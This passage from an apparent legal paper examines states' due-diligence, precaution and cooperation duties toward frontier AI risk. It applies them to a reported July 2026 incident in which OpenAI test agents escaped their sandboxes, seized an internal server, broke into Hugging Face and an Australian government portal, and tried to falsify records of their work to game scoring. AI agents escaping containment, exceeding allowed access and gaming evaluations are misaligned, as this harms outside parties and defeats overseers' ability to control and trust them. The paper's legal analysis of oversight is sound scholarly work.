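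In its 2024 opinion on climate change and the oceans, the full tribunal observed that due diligence is "particularly relevant" where private persons carry out most of the activity. It also specified that a state needs legislation, administrative procedures and a way of enforcing them, with enough vigilance to make the system work. The International Court of Justice adopted both passages a year later.

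### The duty applied to a developer

A state that complained about another state's AI developer would have to show that the activity was under the other state's jurisdiction or control, that the other state knew or should have known of the risk, that the possible harm was significant, that means of reducing the risk were available, and that the other state did not use them.

Jurisdiction is the easiest of these to establish, because a state where a developer has its offices and staff can inspect it, fine it or close it down. If the company trains its models in a data centre in a second country, both states have some jurisdiction, and the International Court of Justice accepted that an injured state may pursue each responsible state separately. Models that anyone can download are harder to supervise, because nobody controls the copies once the developer has published the weights. A state can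 supervise only the decision to publish.

Under the Court's approach, states must "actively pursue the scientific information" they need to judge how likely and how serious a harm is, so a government cannot avoid responsibility by not asking for it. This matters a great deal for AI because developers know far more about their systems than the officials who supervise them.

Developers' public warnings make it still harder for states to plead ignorance. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, respond to these warnings by calling for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. The warnings are already evidence, though rather general, of what governments have had the chance to know. A chief executive who says that AI could be catastrophic has given the government reason to investigate, but has not told it that any particular model is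 dangerous.

Whether a risk is significant depends on both the probability and the severity of the harm, so a small chance can be enough if the harm would be very great. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm expressly include "a low probability of causing disastrous" harm. The articles are not a treaty, but courts cite them. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a hundred can therefore still say that the risk is significant. They would still need some evidence, because one can imagine a disaster from almost any technology.

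The means available to a state include technical methods and its own legal powers. The Court expects states to use readily available technology, with cost as one factor in what is reasonable. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits. If they are right, a state that leads in AI could not easily claim that there was nothing it could have done. No available method can prove that a model is safe, but this step concerns only whether a state could have reduced the risk.

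The last step is to assess the state's effort. A state that passed a good law on testing AI models but gave the regulator no staff would fail, because diligence includes enforcement. A state whose regulator tested a model carefully but missed a capability that no known test could detect would probably not fail. In its 2007 judgment on genocide in Bosnia, which it quoted in the climate case, the International Court of Justice said that a state must employ all means reasonably available but does not have to succeed.

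### How much diligence is due

The required effort increases with the probability and seriousness of the harm. For climate change, the Court called the standard "stringent" and asked for heightened vigilance. It could do so with some confidence because the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had established the basic facts, which the Court treated as beyond dispute.

AI risk has no body of evidence with that standing. The severity of the worst outcomes would raise the standard, but experts disagree about how likely those outcomes are, which would make it harder for a court to say by how much. The standard may also rise quickly, since the Court held that new scientific or technological knowledge can make due diligence more demanding. Supervision that was adequate for the chatbots of 2023 might be plainly negligent for agents that can work unsupervised for days.

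What a state owes also grows with its means, so a state with a strong economy and developed institutions owes more than one without them. The United States and China would therefore be among the states that owe the most, since they have large bureaucracies, technical experts and direct authority over the leading developers.

The Court held that the "current standards" relevant to due diligence may come from non-binding as well as binding norms, including recommended technical practices. If most serious developers tested their models for the ability to help make biological weapons, a government that let one company skip the test would have to justify doing so, even though no treaty required the test.

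### A breach before anyone is hurt

Some of the Court's earlier judgments seemed to imply that a state broke the duty only if harm had actually occurred. Brunnée, in *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change*, reads the 2025 opinion as clarifying that a state can be in breach if it fails to take measures in proportion to the risk, whether or not the failure causes harm. Another state that wants compensation must still prove its loss and show a "sufficiently direct and certain" causal link between the breach and that loss.

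This may be the most valuable part of the opinion for AI, because a rule that applied only after a catastrophe would be nearly useless against one that nobody recovers from. On Brunnée's reading, failing to assess a risk could itself be a violation, since a state can't prevent a harm it hasn't looked for. Other states could then demand that it assess the risk.

It is less certain which other states could complain of a breach. In the climate case, the Court held that every state may do so, even one that has suffered no injury. An uninjured state, however, can demand only that the breach end, that it not happen again and that the victims receive reparation. Brunnée infers that states owe all obligations of harm prevention to the international community as a whole. The inference is sound for the environmental duties Brunnée discusses. But the Court based its conclusion on every state's interest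 in shared environments, so the inference may not extend to damage to a hospital's computer network, which is not a shared environment.

### Harm that is not environmental

All of this assumes that the duty to prevent applies to AI. However, the modern formula for that duty, which the Court repeated in 2025, concerns damage to "the environment of another State". Stolen data, a collapsed payment system or a hospital that cannot admit patients is serious harm, but not environmental damage in any ordinary sense.

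The formula limits the kind of damage covered but not the activity that causes it. If someone used an AI model to sabotage a chemical plant and poison a river across the border, the harm would be environmental even though the tool was software. The release of a dangerous pathogen might also qualify. A state that knew a model could help cause such harm would struggle to argue that the duty to prevent did not apply to it.

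The International Law Commission's 2001 articles go a little further, because they cover harm to people and property as well as the environment. But the harm must come through the "physical consequences" of the activity. The Commission's example is an arms depot. The articles cover the risk that the stored explosives will blow up by accident, which follows from their physical nature, but not the risk that somebody will later use them in a war. On that reasoning, the articles would not cover the misuse of an AI model. Loss of control looks more like the accidental explosion, but it follows from what the software does, not from any physical property of the computers it runs on.

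Advocates can answer that due diligence is not limited to environmental law, pointing to the Tehran case about diplomats, the Bosnia case about genocide, and Corfu Channel about ships. But in the first two cases, treaties imposed the duty, and due diligence only described how hard the state had to try. Advocates need a duty for AI as well as a standard of effort, and of the three cases, only Corfu Channel has a general duty that might serve.

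Governments have already debated this question for cyberspace. In 2015 a group of UN experts from twenty countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed that states "should not knowingly allow their territory to be used" for internationally wrongful acts using information technology. The wording is very close to that of Corfu Channel, but the experts listed it as a voluntary norm, and states have disagreed ever since about whether it reflects a binding duty.

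France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan have said that a general rule about the use of territory applies to computers on that territory, and that the rule doesn't have to be created again for each new technology. Israel has said that it sees neither the practice nor the sense of legal obligation that a customary rule would need. Britain has drawn a similar conclusion, reasoning that if states call something a non-binding norm, they have probably not accepted it as law. New Zealand was not yet convinced either, and added that any such duty should apply only where a state actually knows of the malicious activity, and should require only reasonable steps to end it.

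Legal scholars have been more confident than governments. Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, belongs to the Oxford Process, a group formed during the COVID-19 pandemic. According to Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI*, the group's statements on how international law applies to cyber operations each carried more than a hundred signatures from leaders in the field, and it plans to take up AI. Such statements can persuade a court, but they do not count as the state practice that Britain and Israel say is missing.

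The dispute makes it harder to apply the existing duty to AI. Cyberattacks have caused damage across borders for decades, yet governments still disagree about whether a general duty of diligence covers them. Frontier AI has a much shorter record, so a government that rejects the duty for hackers' conduct would probably reject it for AI developers' conduct too.

Even the supporters' version of the cyber duty would not do everything that AI requires. The Tallinn Manual, an influential restatement of the law on cyber operations, recognises a duty to stop serious operations that a state knows about, but not a general duty to take preventive measures. Environmental law, by contrast, requires a state to assess a risky project before it begins. A duty modelled on the cyber rule would oblige a government to act once it learned that an AI agent was attacking a foreign network, while one modelled on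 environmental law would oblige it to have examined the agent beforehand. Regulating frontier AI depends mostly on this duty of prior assessment.

A court might still close the gap. In the climate case, several states argued that the duty to prevent covered only direct harm from one state to another, and the International Court of Justice rejected the argument. The court has shown that it will extend the duty to a new kind of problem, but it based that extension on earlier statements about the environment, and it would have no equivalent to rely on for AI.

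The gap is also probably smaller in practice. Some frontier models could plausibly help to cause environmental damage abroad, and the existing duty requires states to supervise those models. To do so, a state needs much the same regulator as it would need to address attacks on hospitals and banks. It could in theory limit inspections to chemical sabotage, but it seems to have little reason to do so.

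### What a declaration would do about the gap

Declaring frontier AI risk a common concern of humankind would not by itself close the gap, because the duty to prevent harm does not come from that phrase.

The text would be more useful at the second and third steps. A government that had voted to recognise "the risk of severe cross-border harm" from AI could not then claim that it had no reason to know of the risk, or that the possible harm was trivial. Under the Court's approach to non-binding norms, the text could also help show what a careful state was expected to do at the time.

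The cyber norm is a warning about drafting, however. States chose the word "should" in order to reach agreement, and Britain later treated the voluntary label as evidence that no binding duty existed. A General Assembly resolution that merely "urges" states to supervise AI developers could have the same effect. To avoid this, its drafters might add a sentence such as the following:

> *Recalling* every state's obligation not to knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states, and *affirming* that this obligation applies to activities involving AI systems.

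This sentence would do more to close the gap than the words "common concern", but it would be much harder to get adopted, because the governments that doubt that the duty applies in cyberspace would immediately see its purpose.

### The argument that states must already regulate

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, the law professors Bryan Druzin, Anatole Boute and Michael Ramsden try to avoid the gap differently, by combining the precautionary principle with the right to life. They focus on the risk of human extinction.

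The authors start by distinguishing different forms of scientific uncertainty. Scientists may agree that a risk exists, accept that it is possible without knowing how likely it is, or disagree about whether there is a threat. The authors put extinction by AI in the last category. They think precaution is especially important there because a society that loses control of a system more intelligent than itself may be unable to correct the mistake.

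"Framing Frontier AI Risk as a Common Concern of Humankind" argues that precaution is a general principle of international law, though it is best known from environmental law. States have written it into treaties on chemicals and biotechnology, and a World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on food safety lets governments act provisionally when the evidence is insufficient. The 1972 and 1992 declarations that shaped environmental law also covered human life and health. As a parallel, the paper cites the small island states that asked for action on climate change in 1991, when the science was less firm than it is now. Their representative from Vanuatu told the negotiators, "The proof, we fear, will kill us."

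Druzin, Boute and Ramsden prefer to read the precautionary principle as requiring a state to act even without full proof, rather than merely permitting it to. They rely on the 2011 seabed opinion and on decisions of European courts. In *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), for example, the European Court of Human Rights referred to the principle when it found that Romania had failed to assess an industrial risk properly and inform the public about it.

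The argument takes its binding rule from the right to life. Human rights law obliges a state to protect people's lives from private threats as well as to refrain from killing them. *Framing Frontier AI Risk as a Common Concern of Humankind* concludes that a state must create a legal framework that binds private AI companies while the threat is still uncertain, because precaution is part of the duty to protect life. The choice of human rights is also strategic, because governments damage their reputations by violating them.

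Druzin, Boute and Ramsden's most radical suggestion is to reverse the burden of proof. Normally those who want to restrict an activity have to show that it is dangerous. Under the proposal, developers would have to show that their products are safe, since they hold most of the information. The paper points to the UN's 1982 World Charter for Nature, under which activities should not proceed when people do not fully understand the potential harms. Under a 1992 treaty on the north-east Atlantic, states that wanted to keep the option of dumping certain radioactive waste at sea had to report studies showing that dumping would not be hazardous. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden concede that the reversal does not yet have enough international support to count as law.

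### How far the argument holds

Two WTO rulings count against the claim that precaution is a general principle. In 1998, in the dispute over Europe's ban on hormone-treated beef, the Appellate Body observed that the principle still awaited "authoritative formulation", at least outside environmental law. In 2006, a panel on genetically modified crops noted that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as general or customary law. The International Court of Justice has since accepted that precaution guides due diligence, which considerably strengthens the argument as it applies to environmental risks, but the court has not extended that conclusion to other risks.

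Trade law gives much more support to the weaker reading. When Canada challenged France's ban on asbestos, the WTO Appellate Body held in 2001 that a government may rely in good faith on a minority scientific opinion if that opinion is qualified and respected. A state that restricted dangerous AI models could cite this ruling against a trade complaint. It would still have to meet trade law's other conditions, and the ruling would not help anyone force a reluctant government to act.

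A state may adopt the paper's reversed burden of proof, but international law does not oblige it to. In Pulp Mills, Argentina wanted Uruguay to prove that the mill would be harmless, and the Court answered that a precautionary approach does not reverse the burden of proof. That ruling concerned the burden between two states in court, so a government can still make companies prove safety to its own regulator, as governments already do with new medicines.

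In the climate case, the Court said that a state that stays outside the climate treaties and does not cooperate with their members in an equivalent way has the "full burden" of showing that its policies satisfy customary law. Applying a similar rule to AI would require widely accepted treaties to serve as the benchmark. A framework convention on AI might eventually do so.

As drafted, the proposed rule is also both too strict and too narrow. It would keep every AI product off the market until people fully understand its potential adverse effects. Nobody fully understands a large AI model, so a regulator who applied the rule literally could never approve one. The rule also would not cover a model that a company used only internally, even though that model could escape control too. A workable version would require strong evidence that a model lacks certain dangerous capabilities, or that the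 safeguards around them work, before a company used the model for anything important.

The main treaty protecting the right to life, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, limits each party's duties to people "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The International Court of Justice has long held that this can include people abroad, for instance those under military occupation, but in the climate case it declined to decide when a state has jurisdiction outside its territory. Regional courts have disagreed. In 2017 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights accepted that people harmed by pollution from another country can come under that country's jurisdiction, while in 2024 the European Court of Human Rights refused to let young people in Portugal bring climate claims against 32 other states.

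The Covenant is even harder to apply to the two leading AI states. China has signed but never ratified it, and the United States has ratified it but has long maintained that it does not apply abroad. A patient in Kenya whose hospital went dark would have little hope of a claim against either government under this treaty.

Extinction is a special case, however, because a system that threatened everyone would threaten Americans in America and Chinese people in China. Each government would owe its own population protection, and foreigners would benefit without having any claim of their own. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden are concerned with extinction, so the territorial limit does little damage to their central argument. It does far more damage to any attempt to use human rights against the smaller disasters that most people would consider more likely.

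The cost-benefit objection is more basic. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom the article quotes, has argued that precaution "threatens to be paralyzing", because regulation and inaction both carry risks. If AI finds new medicines, people will also die because of delay, and a precautionary principle that counted only the risks of developing AI would be hard to defend. Industry groups made a cruder version of this argument against California's 2024 bill on frontier models, which one group dismissed as "speculative fiction about imagined threats".

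Druzin, Boute and Ramsden reply that the benefits of AI do not justify delaying regulation when everything could be lost. Irreversibility is a good reason to give extra weight to that possible loss. A medicine delayed by two years can still help later patients, though not those who died waiting for it. But the reply supports regulation in general and does not help to choose between measures. The standard wording of the precautionary principle, from the 1992 Rio Declaration, refers to "cost-effective measures", and costs vary enormously. Requiring a developer to report serious incidents costs very little. A long moratorium on new models might cost a great deal, and a court would want much better evidence before finding that a state had to impose one.

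The Council of Europe's convention, the one treaty on AI, is similarly cautious. It requires parties to assess whether certain uses of AI call for a moratorium or a ban, but leaves the decision to them.

### A checklist for a diligent state

Any state may regulate the companies on its territory, so international law at least permits all the measures below, subject to the state's trade and human rights commitments. The table gives the strongest label justified for each measure in late 2026. The middle column assumes a plausible risk of significant environmental damage in another country, where the duty to prevent clearly applies. The last column covers other severe harm, where whether the duty applies is disputed.

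| Measure | Risk of environmental harm abroad | Risk of other severe harm abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Laws on frontier developers and a body to enforce them | Required | Encouraged |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities before release | Required, in a form the state chooses | Encouraged |
| Incident reports from developers to the government | Required, or an equally good way of monitoring them | Encouraged |
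| Notice to the government before training or release | Permitted | Permitted |
| Licences for the most capable systems | Encouraged | Permitted |
| Power to halt training or withdraw a model | Required | Permitted |
| Proof of safety by the developer before release | Permitted | Permitted |

The entries marked "required" are inferences from the climate opinion and the cases behind it, and no court has yet applied them to AI. Testing is on the list because the International Court of Justice treats environmental impact assessment as one form of a wider duty to assess risks, and largely lets each state decide what the assessment contains. The power to halt follows from the need for an enforcement mechanism, since a government that foresaw a disaster but had no legal means of stopping the company could hardly claim to have used all the means at its disposal.

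"Encouraged" in the last column mostly reflects General Assembly resolution 78/265, in which states encouraged one another to develop regulatory frameworks for AI, test systems before deployment and make incidents easier to report. The resolution does not mention licensing or a power to halt. Licensing has a stronger entry in the middle column because the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, which the General Assembly has commended to governments, would have states authorise hazardous activities in advance.

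A state could meet the requirement to monitor developers without demanding advance notice or licences, for example by stationing inspectors in the companies. But withdrawing a model achieves very little once thousands of people have copies of it, so if anyone will be able to download a model, a diligent state would need to finish testing it, and be able to block its release, before the developer published the weights.

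## Testing that duty on a real incident: the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI agents

In July 2026, several hundred AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a New York company that runs a website where developers share AI models and data. Nobody had told the agents to do this. Most of the harm stayed inside the United States, so the case would be a weak basis for an international claim, but its unusually good records show which parts of such a claim would be easy to prove.

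### What the agents did

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. According to its technical report on the incident, it ran the tests in "sandboxes", isolated computers that were supposed to have no internet access, and switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. An internal research model that the company never intended to release did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model meant for customers, played a smaller part.

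Agents had begun leaving notes for one another on an internal server during training in May, and by 26 May some had reached the internet through it. A team inside the company noticed. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the agents' message board, and the people on call decided that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the server had crashed, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. They made repairs, and the tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that the leaders handling the July alert did not understand what the message board meant.

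A day later, agents were on the internet again. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 20 July it connected the attack to its own tests, and it told the public the next day.

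The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. METR counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks, and they seem to have broken into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. The attack gained them nothing because OpenAI's version of the test did not contain the check they were trying to fool.

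A court would have to treat this evidence with some care. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, relied on AI tools to read most of the material, and did not verify the company's own report. Their investigation did not cover the escapes during training. Almost everything known about the warnings of May and June therefore comes from OpenAI. In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice let Britain rely more freely on inference because Albania controlled the place where the evidence was. A state without access to OpenAI's logs would ask for the same freedom.

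### Jurisdiction, knowledge, harm and means

The United States clearly has jurisdiction over OpenAI, which has its headquarters in San Francisco, and could regulate the company's tests even if some of the servers were abroad.

Knowledge is harder to prove, because the duty falls on the state and nearly all the evidence is about the company. OpenAI's staff had at least three warnings before 7 July. A claimant would have to show that American officials knew of them, or would have known if they had made reasonable enquiries.

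"Would have known" looks more promising. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. President Trump's order of June 2026 sought early access to frontier models, which suggests the government saw some risk in them. Under the climate opinion, a state must seek out the information it needs. If developers had been required to report any escape from a test, a regulator would have learned of the events of May more than a month before the attack.

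The harm to Hugging Face was probably legally significant. The International Law Commission defines significant harm as more than detectable but not necessarily serious, and an administrator-level break-in costs a company real money. But Hugging Face is an American company, and harm done to it by another American company is a matter for American law. OpenAI reports that agents took credentials from Hugging Face servers in four regions. If one of those regions was in Europe, a European government could point to some damage on its own territory, though not much.

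Another state could get around this with Brunnée's reading of the climate opinion, under which a state can breach the duty by failing to act on a risk, even if no harm follows. The tests endangered any computer connected to the internet, and the agents did not choose their targets by nationality, so that state could argue that Hugging Face was harmed only by chance. This is a good argument about risk, but it works only if the duty covers computer networks.

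OpenAI's own repairs are the best evidence that the means to prevent the break-in existed. Within days of the discovery, it had blocked the test from running and cut off outbound traffic. It also ran the automatic reviewer from its commercial products over records of the attack and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI had a reason to switch off safeguards, since they hide what a model can do, but that reason does not apply to monitoring. A reviewer that only monitored the agents and raised an alarm would not have distorted the measurement, and a government could have required one without imposing much of a burden.

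### The same event at a foreign hospital

Suppose everything up to 10 July had happened as it did, but the agents had then searched for answers on the network of a Kenyan hospital group instead. They disabled the network for three days, and patients died.

The harm would now be serious and in another country, but still not environmental, so Kenya would have to rely on Corfu Channel, which covers only what a state knowingly allows. On the known facts, American officials were not watching OpenAI's tests, and the company did not understand what its agents had done until a week after they finished. Kenya would lose under most versions of the cyber rule, because the United States did not know about the attack while it was under way. If the duty required states to assess risks beforehand, as environmental law does, Kenya would have a strong case.

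One real incident comes fairly close to this. On 18 June an OpenAI agent looking for figures on Australia's spending on medicines broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (Stone, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the break-in only 54 days later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said officials heard about it almost three months after it happened, according to *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026).

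Australia is the only state known to be able to show an intrusion into a government system. The Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* describes the breach as perhaps the first of its kind. A claim would not require intent, because the wrong would be the American failure to supervise. Damage would be harder to show. California's complaint refers to attacks on foreign government databases "storing sensitive health information", but Stone describes the portal as a separate system, and the Australian government has found no evidence that the agents accessed anyone's patient records. The damage Australia could claim is therefore mostly the cost of the investigation.

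Australia was not the only foreign target. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes how a swarm of agents took over a German site earlier in the year. OpenAI has told California that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These facts help a claimant show that harm abroad was likely, but most became public too late to prove what the United States knew in early July.

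The date matters because, after OpenAI's announcement on 21 July, no American official could plausibly claim not to know that agents could escape from a test and attack strangers. If the Kenyan hospital had gone dark in October, the United States would have to explain what it had done since July.

### What the United States did

Actions by all levels of American government count for this purpose. In 1999, in a case about a German national on death row, the International Court of Justice told the United States that its responsibility extended to the acts of the governor of Arizona. So a law or lawsuit in California is part of the American effort, even if the federal government had no role in it.

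The voluntary federal framework ordered in June would not have applied to the model that led the attack, because the framework covers only models awaiting release and OpenAI never planned to release that one. A company could have cooperated fully with the framework and still run the same tests in the same way.

On 12 June the Commerce Department also used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October 2026, Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* described the result as licensing in practice.

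This record would help and hurt the United States. It shows a government that was paying attention to frontier models, but also one that could stop a leading developer when it wanted to, which rules out any plea that it lacked the means. Export controls are admittedly an awkward tool for a model that never leaves the company. (They might still reach one, because American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign employee as an export.)

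The most relevant law was California's statute on frontier AI. Since January 2026 it has required the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. But a loss of control counts as such an incident only if it kills or injures someone. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls can also count, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. METR found that agents had tried to falsify the records of their own work, which might qualify, although they were trying to deceive the scoring system. On a narrow reading, OpenAI would not have to report its agents attacking another company, even if it watched them do so for days.

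Most of the official reaction afterwards came from US states. Alabama demanded answers from OpenAI by subpoena in August (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California sued on 16 November. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that California calls the company a public nuisance and wants a judge to order it to change its practices and surrender any profits from them. OpenAI answered that the suit singled it out for a problem every major lab had identified, and that it had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

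In an international case, both sides would cite California's suit: the United States as an example of enforcement, and Kenya for the passage in which an American attorney general calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Those words are an allegation in a pending case, so a court could not treat them as established fact, but the United States would find them embarrassing to argue against.

### Finding the reasonable standard

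To decide whether this effort was reasonable, a court would probably look at what other governments with large AI industries or markets required at the time.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against cyberattack, and report serious incidents without undue delay. These duties have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine providers for breaking them until 2 August 2026, three weeks after the break-in. The act also exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. It would cover GPT-5.6 Sol once OpenAI offered that model in Europe, but it might never cover the research model.

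A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI signed in 2025, narrows that gap. Companies that sign it agree to manage risks throughout a model's life and to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public in China and exclude organisations that develop models without offering them to the public, so a purely internal test would fall outside them. China's general rules on cybersecurity incidents are much stricter about time. Since November 2025, ordinary network operators have had four hours to report a major incident, and operators of critical infrastructure have had one hour.

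If all three reporting rules had covered what OpenAI's staff discovered on 5 July, the Chinese deadline would have fallen that same day. The European deadline would have been 10 July, a day before agents began to compromise Hugging Face's servers, and California's would have been 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

A court could not infer from this that states must license AI tests or approve them in advance, because neither Europe nor China clearly required it. It could reasonably conclude that a diligent state requires developers to tell some authority promptly when they lose control of a model. The federal government appears to have fallen short of that standard, and California's definition was too narrow to make up for it. The United States has a better defence on unreleased models. Its rules largely did not cover them, but neither did anyone else's, and a court would hesitate to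 call a government careless for a gap its peers shared. That defence was good in early July but weakens with each month the gap remains.

### Causation and reparation

To get compensation, Kenya would have to prove causation, which is difficult when the breach is a failure to act. In the Bosnia case, the International Court of Justice held that Serbia had failed to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica. It gave Bosnia a formal declaration that Serbia was in the wrong but no money, because it could not say with sufficient certainty that Serbia would have averted the killings if it had done its duty.

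Kenya would have to prove that a proper reporting rule would have led OpenAI to inform a regulator, that the regulator would have understood the danger better than OpenAI's own managers did, and that it would have stopped the tests before 8 July. The last step is the hardest to prove. OpenAI has admitted that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, which helps Kenya's case, but a regulator that heard on 5 July would have had less than three days to act. Kenya would have a stronger case if it relied on what happened in May, because a regulator that learned then that agents were reaching the internet would have had six weeks to insist on better isolation.

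The Court has been more generous to a claimant at least once. In 2022, when it ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million for the consequences of its invasion, the Court made Uganda prove that a particular injury in the district it had occupied was not due to its lack of vigilance. Kenya could ask for the same treatment but should not expect it, because an occupying army controls a territory far more completely than a government controls a software company.

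A state can demand cessation, the end of a continuing breach, without proving loss. If the breach is a lack of supervision, it lasts until supervision exists, regardless of what OpenAI has repaired. The United States would have to set up a working system, and Kenya could ask for assurances that the failure would not be repeated. A court would probably let the United States decide how to design the system. In 2004, the International Court of Justice found that the United States had denied Mexican prisoners their consular rights, and ordered it to review their cases by means of its "own choosing".

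For Australia, and for any state that had a narrow escape, this would be worth more than compensation.

### Which court could hear the claim

The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both states consent. The United States withdrew its general consent in 1985, after the Court agreed to hear Nicaragua's case against it. The People's Republic of China has never given general consent. Unless an existing treaty covered the dispute, Kenya would need a special agreement with the United States. The Trail Smelter case went to arbitration under such an agreement, but the United States was the injured party and Canada was willing to arbitrate.

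A judgment would not guarantee compliance either. In 2008 the US Supreme Court held that the International Court of Justice's 2004 ruling on Mexican prisoners was not directly enforceable in American courts, and Texas executed one of the prisoners that August. In 1949 the International Court ordered Albania to pay Britain about £844,000 for the Corfu Channel deaths and damage, but Albania did not settle the matter until 1992.

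The General Assembly could ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion without American consent. The judges could then explain what states owe one another for the conduct of AI developers, which would help later claimants, but they could not award the hospital anything.

Realistically, the hospital's owners would sue OpenAI in California for negligence. They would have to prove that the company was careless, and its own report and METR's would be valuable evidence. They would not need to prove anything about the US government. A suit against that government would have little chance of succeeding, because Kenyan courts would normally have to respect its immunity and the American statute that lets people sue it for negligence excludes claims that arise abroad. Kenya could complain at once about damage to a public hospital, but it would generally have to wait for private owners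 to try the American courts before taking up their case.

The International Law Commission recommended this kind of arrangement in 2006. Under its principles, states should ensure that victims of hazardous activities in another country get prompt and adequate compensation, normally from the operator. The principles are not binding and, like the Commission's 2001 articles, concern physical hazards. California's suit does nothing directly for foreign victims, but an order to contain the tests properly would still protect them.

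### What a declaration would have changed

Imagine that in 2025 the General Assembly had recognised the risk of severe cross-border harm from the most capable AI systems as a common concern of humankind, and that the United States had voted in favour.

Under the declaration, the Hugging Face incident would have looked less like a domestic matter. The declaration would have concerned risk, and 700 agents attacking a company unrelated to their task is good evidence of one. Other governments would not have had to show damage of their own before asking how the United States supervised such tests, though it could still have said correctly that it had injured no foreign state. American diplomats might also have replied that a few copied repositories were not "severe" harm, so a drafter who wanted the declaration to cover near misses would be wise to mention them.

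In the hospital case, the declaration would help Kenya most in showing that the United States knew of the danger, since it would have formally recognised it a year earlier. A court might also judge the voluntary June framework more strictly, because the US government would already have accepted that the danger reached beyond its borders. Kenya would still have to show that the duty covers a hospital's computers, unless the declaration said so.

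It would not have helped prove causation or given any court the power to hear the case. For a court to have that power, Kenya would need a treaty that had an article on disputes and that the United States had joined before the hospital outage.

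## Duties to cooperate, warn and share information

A warning in June would have helped the Kenyan hospital more than a judgment years later. By June, OpenAI's staff knew that agents under test had reached the internet, and a hospital that hears of such a danger can at least disconnect the machines that don't need to be online. States have a duty to cooperate under international law, which sometimes requires them to notify one another of dangers, consult and exchange information. It is uncertain how far this duty covers AI, and governments that know something dangerous often have respectable reasons for keeping it to themselves.

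### What good faith demands

The UN Charter is the broadest source of the duty to cooperate. Article 1 makes cooperation on economic, social, cultural and humanitarian problems one of the UN's purposes, and in Article 56 the members pledge joint and separate action towards similar aims. Neither article is specific to the environment, so an advocate would not have to extend their scope to cover AI, as they would with the duty to prevent harm. But the articles don't specify whom a state must warn, or about what. The customary duty is more detailed, but in the climate case the International Court of Justice recognised it only for the protection of the environment.

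The Court justified that duty partly on the practical ground that uncoordinated efforts by states "may not lead to a meaningful result". The same is true of AI, where a country that keeps a dangerous model off the market gains little if a developer elsewhere publishes an equally dangerous one a month later.

Under paragraph 304 of the opinion, the duty to cooperate requires states to make "good faith efforts" to find suitable forms of collective action, but not to conclude treaties. In paragraph 306 the Court added that a state may not present what it does as an "entirely voluntary contribution which cannot be subjected to scrutiny". If this standard applied to AI, the United States could reject any particular treaty, but it could not refuse to discuss the subject.

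A state that is notified of a planned project cannot veto it. In the 1950s France planned to divert water from Lake Lanoux, in the Pyrenees, which fed a river flowing into Spain. Spain argued that France needed its consent. An arbitral tribunal held in 1957 that France could go ahead once it had consulted Spain in good faith and taken its interests into account. But failing to consult can itself be a breach. In Pulp Mills, Uruguay broke its treaty duty by authorising the mills before informing the joint river commission, although the Court found no unlawful pollution. Argentina won a declaration that Uruguay had breached this duty, but the mill stayed open.

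The Court wrote in paragraph 299 of the climate opinion that due diligence "sometimes" implies a duty to notify and consult. The duty arises when a planned activity creates a risk of significant harm and the state needs to notify and consult others to work out how to prevent it. A state that could deal with the danger alone might therefore have no duty to notify others.

The MOX Plant case shows what a court may order when a state asks for information before any harm has occurred. In 2001 Ireland tried to stop Britain from opening a plant at Sellafield, on the Irish Sea, to make nuclear fuel from mixed oxides (MOX) of uranium and plutonium. Ireland feared radioactive pollution and complained that Britain had given it too little information. It asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) to suspend the plant's authorisation until arbitrators could hear the case.

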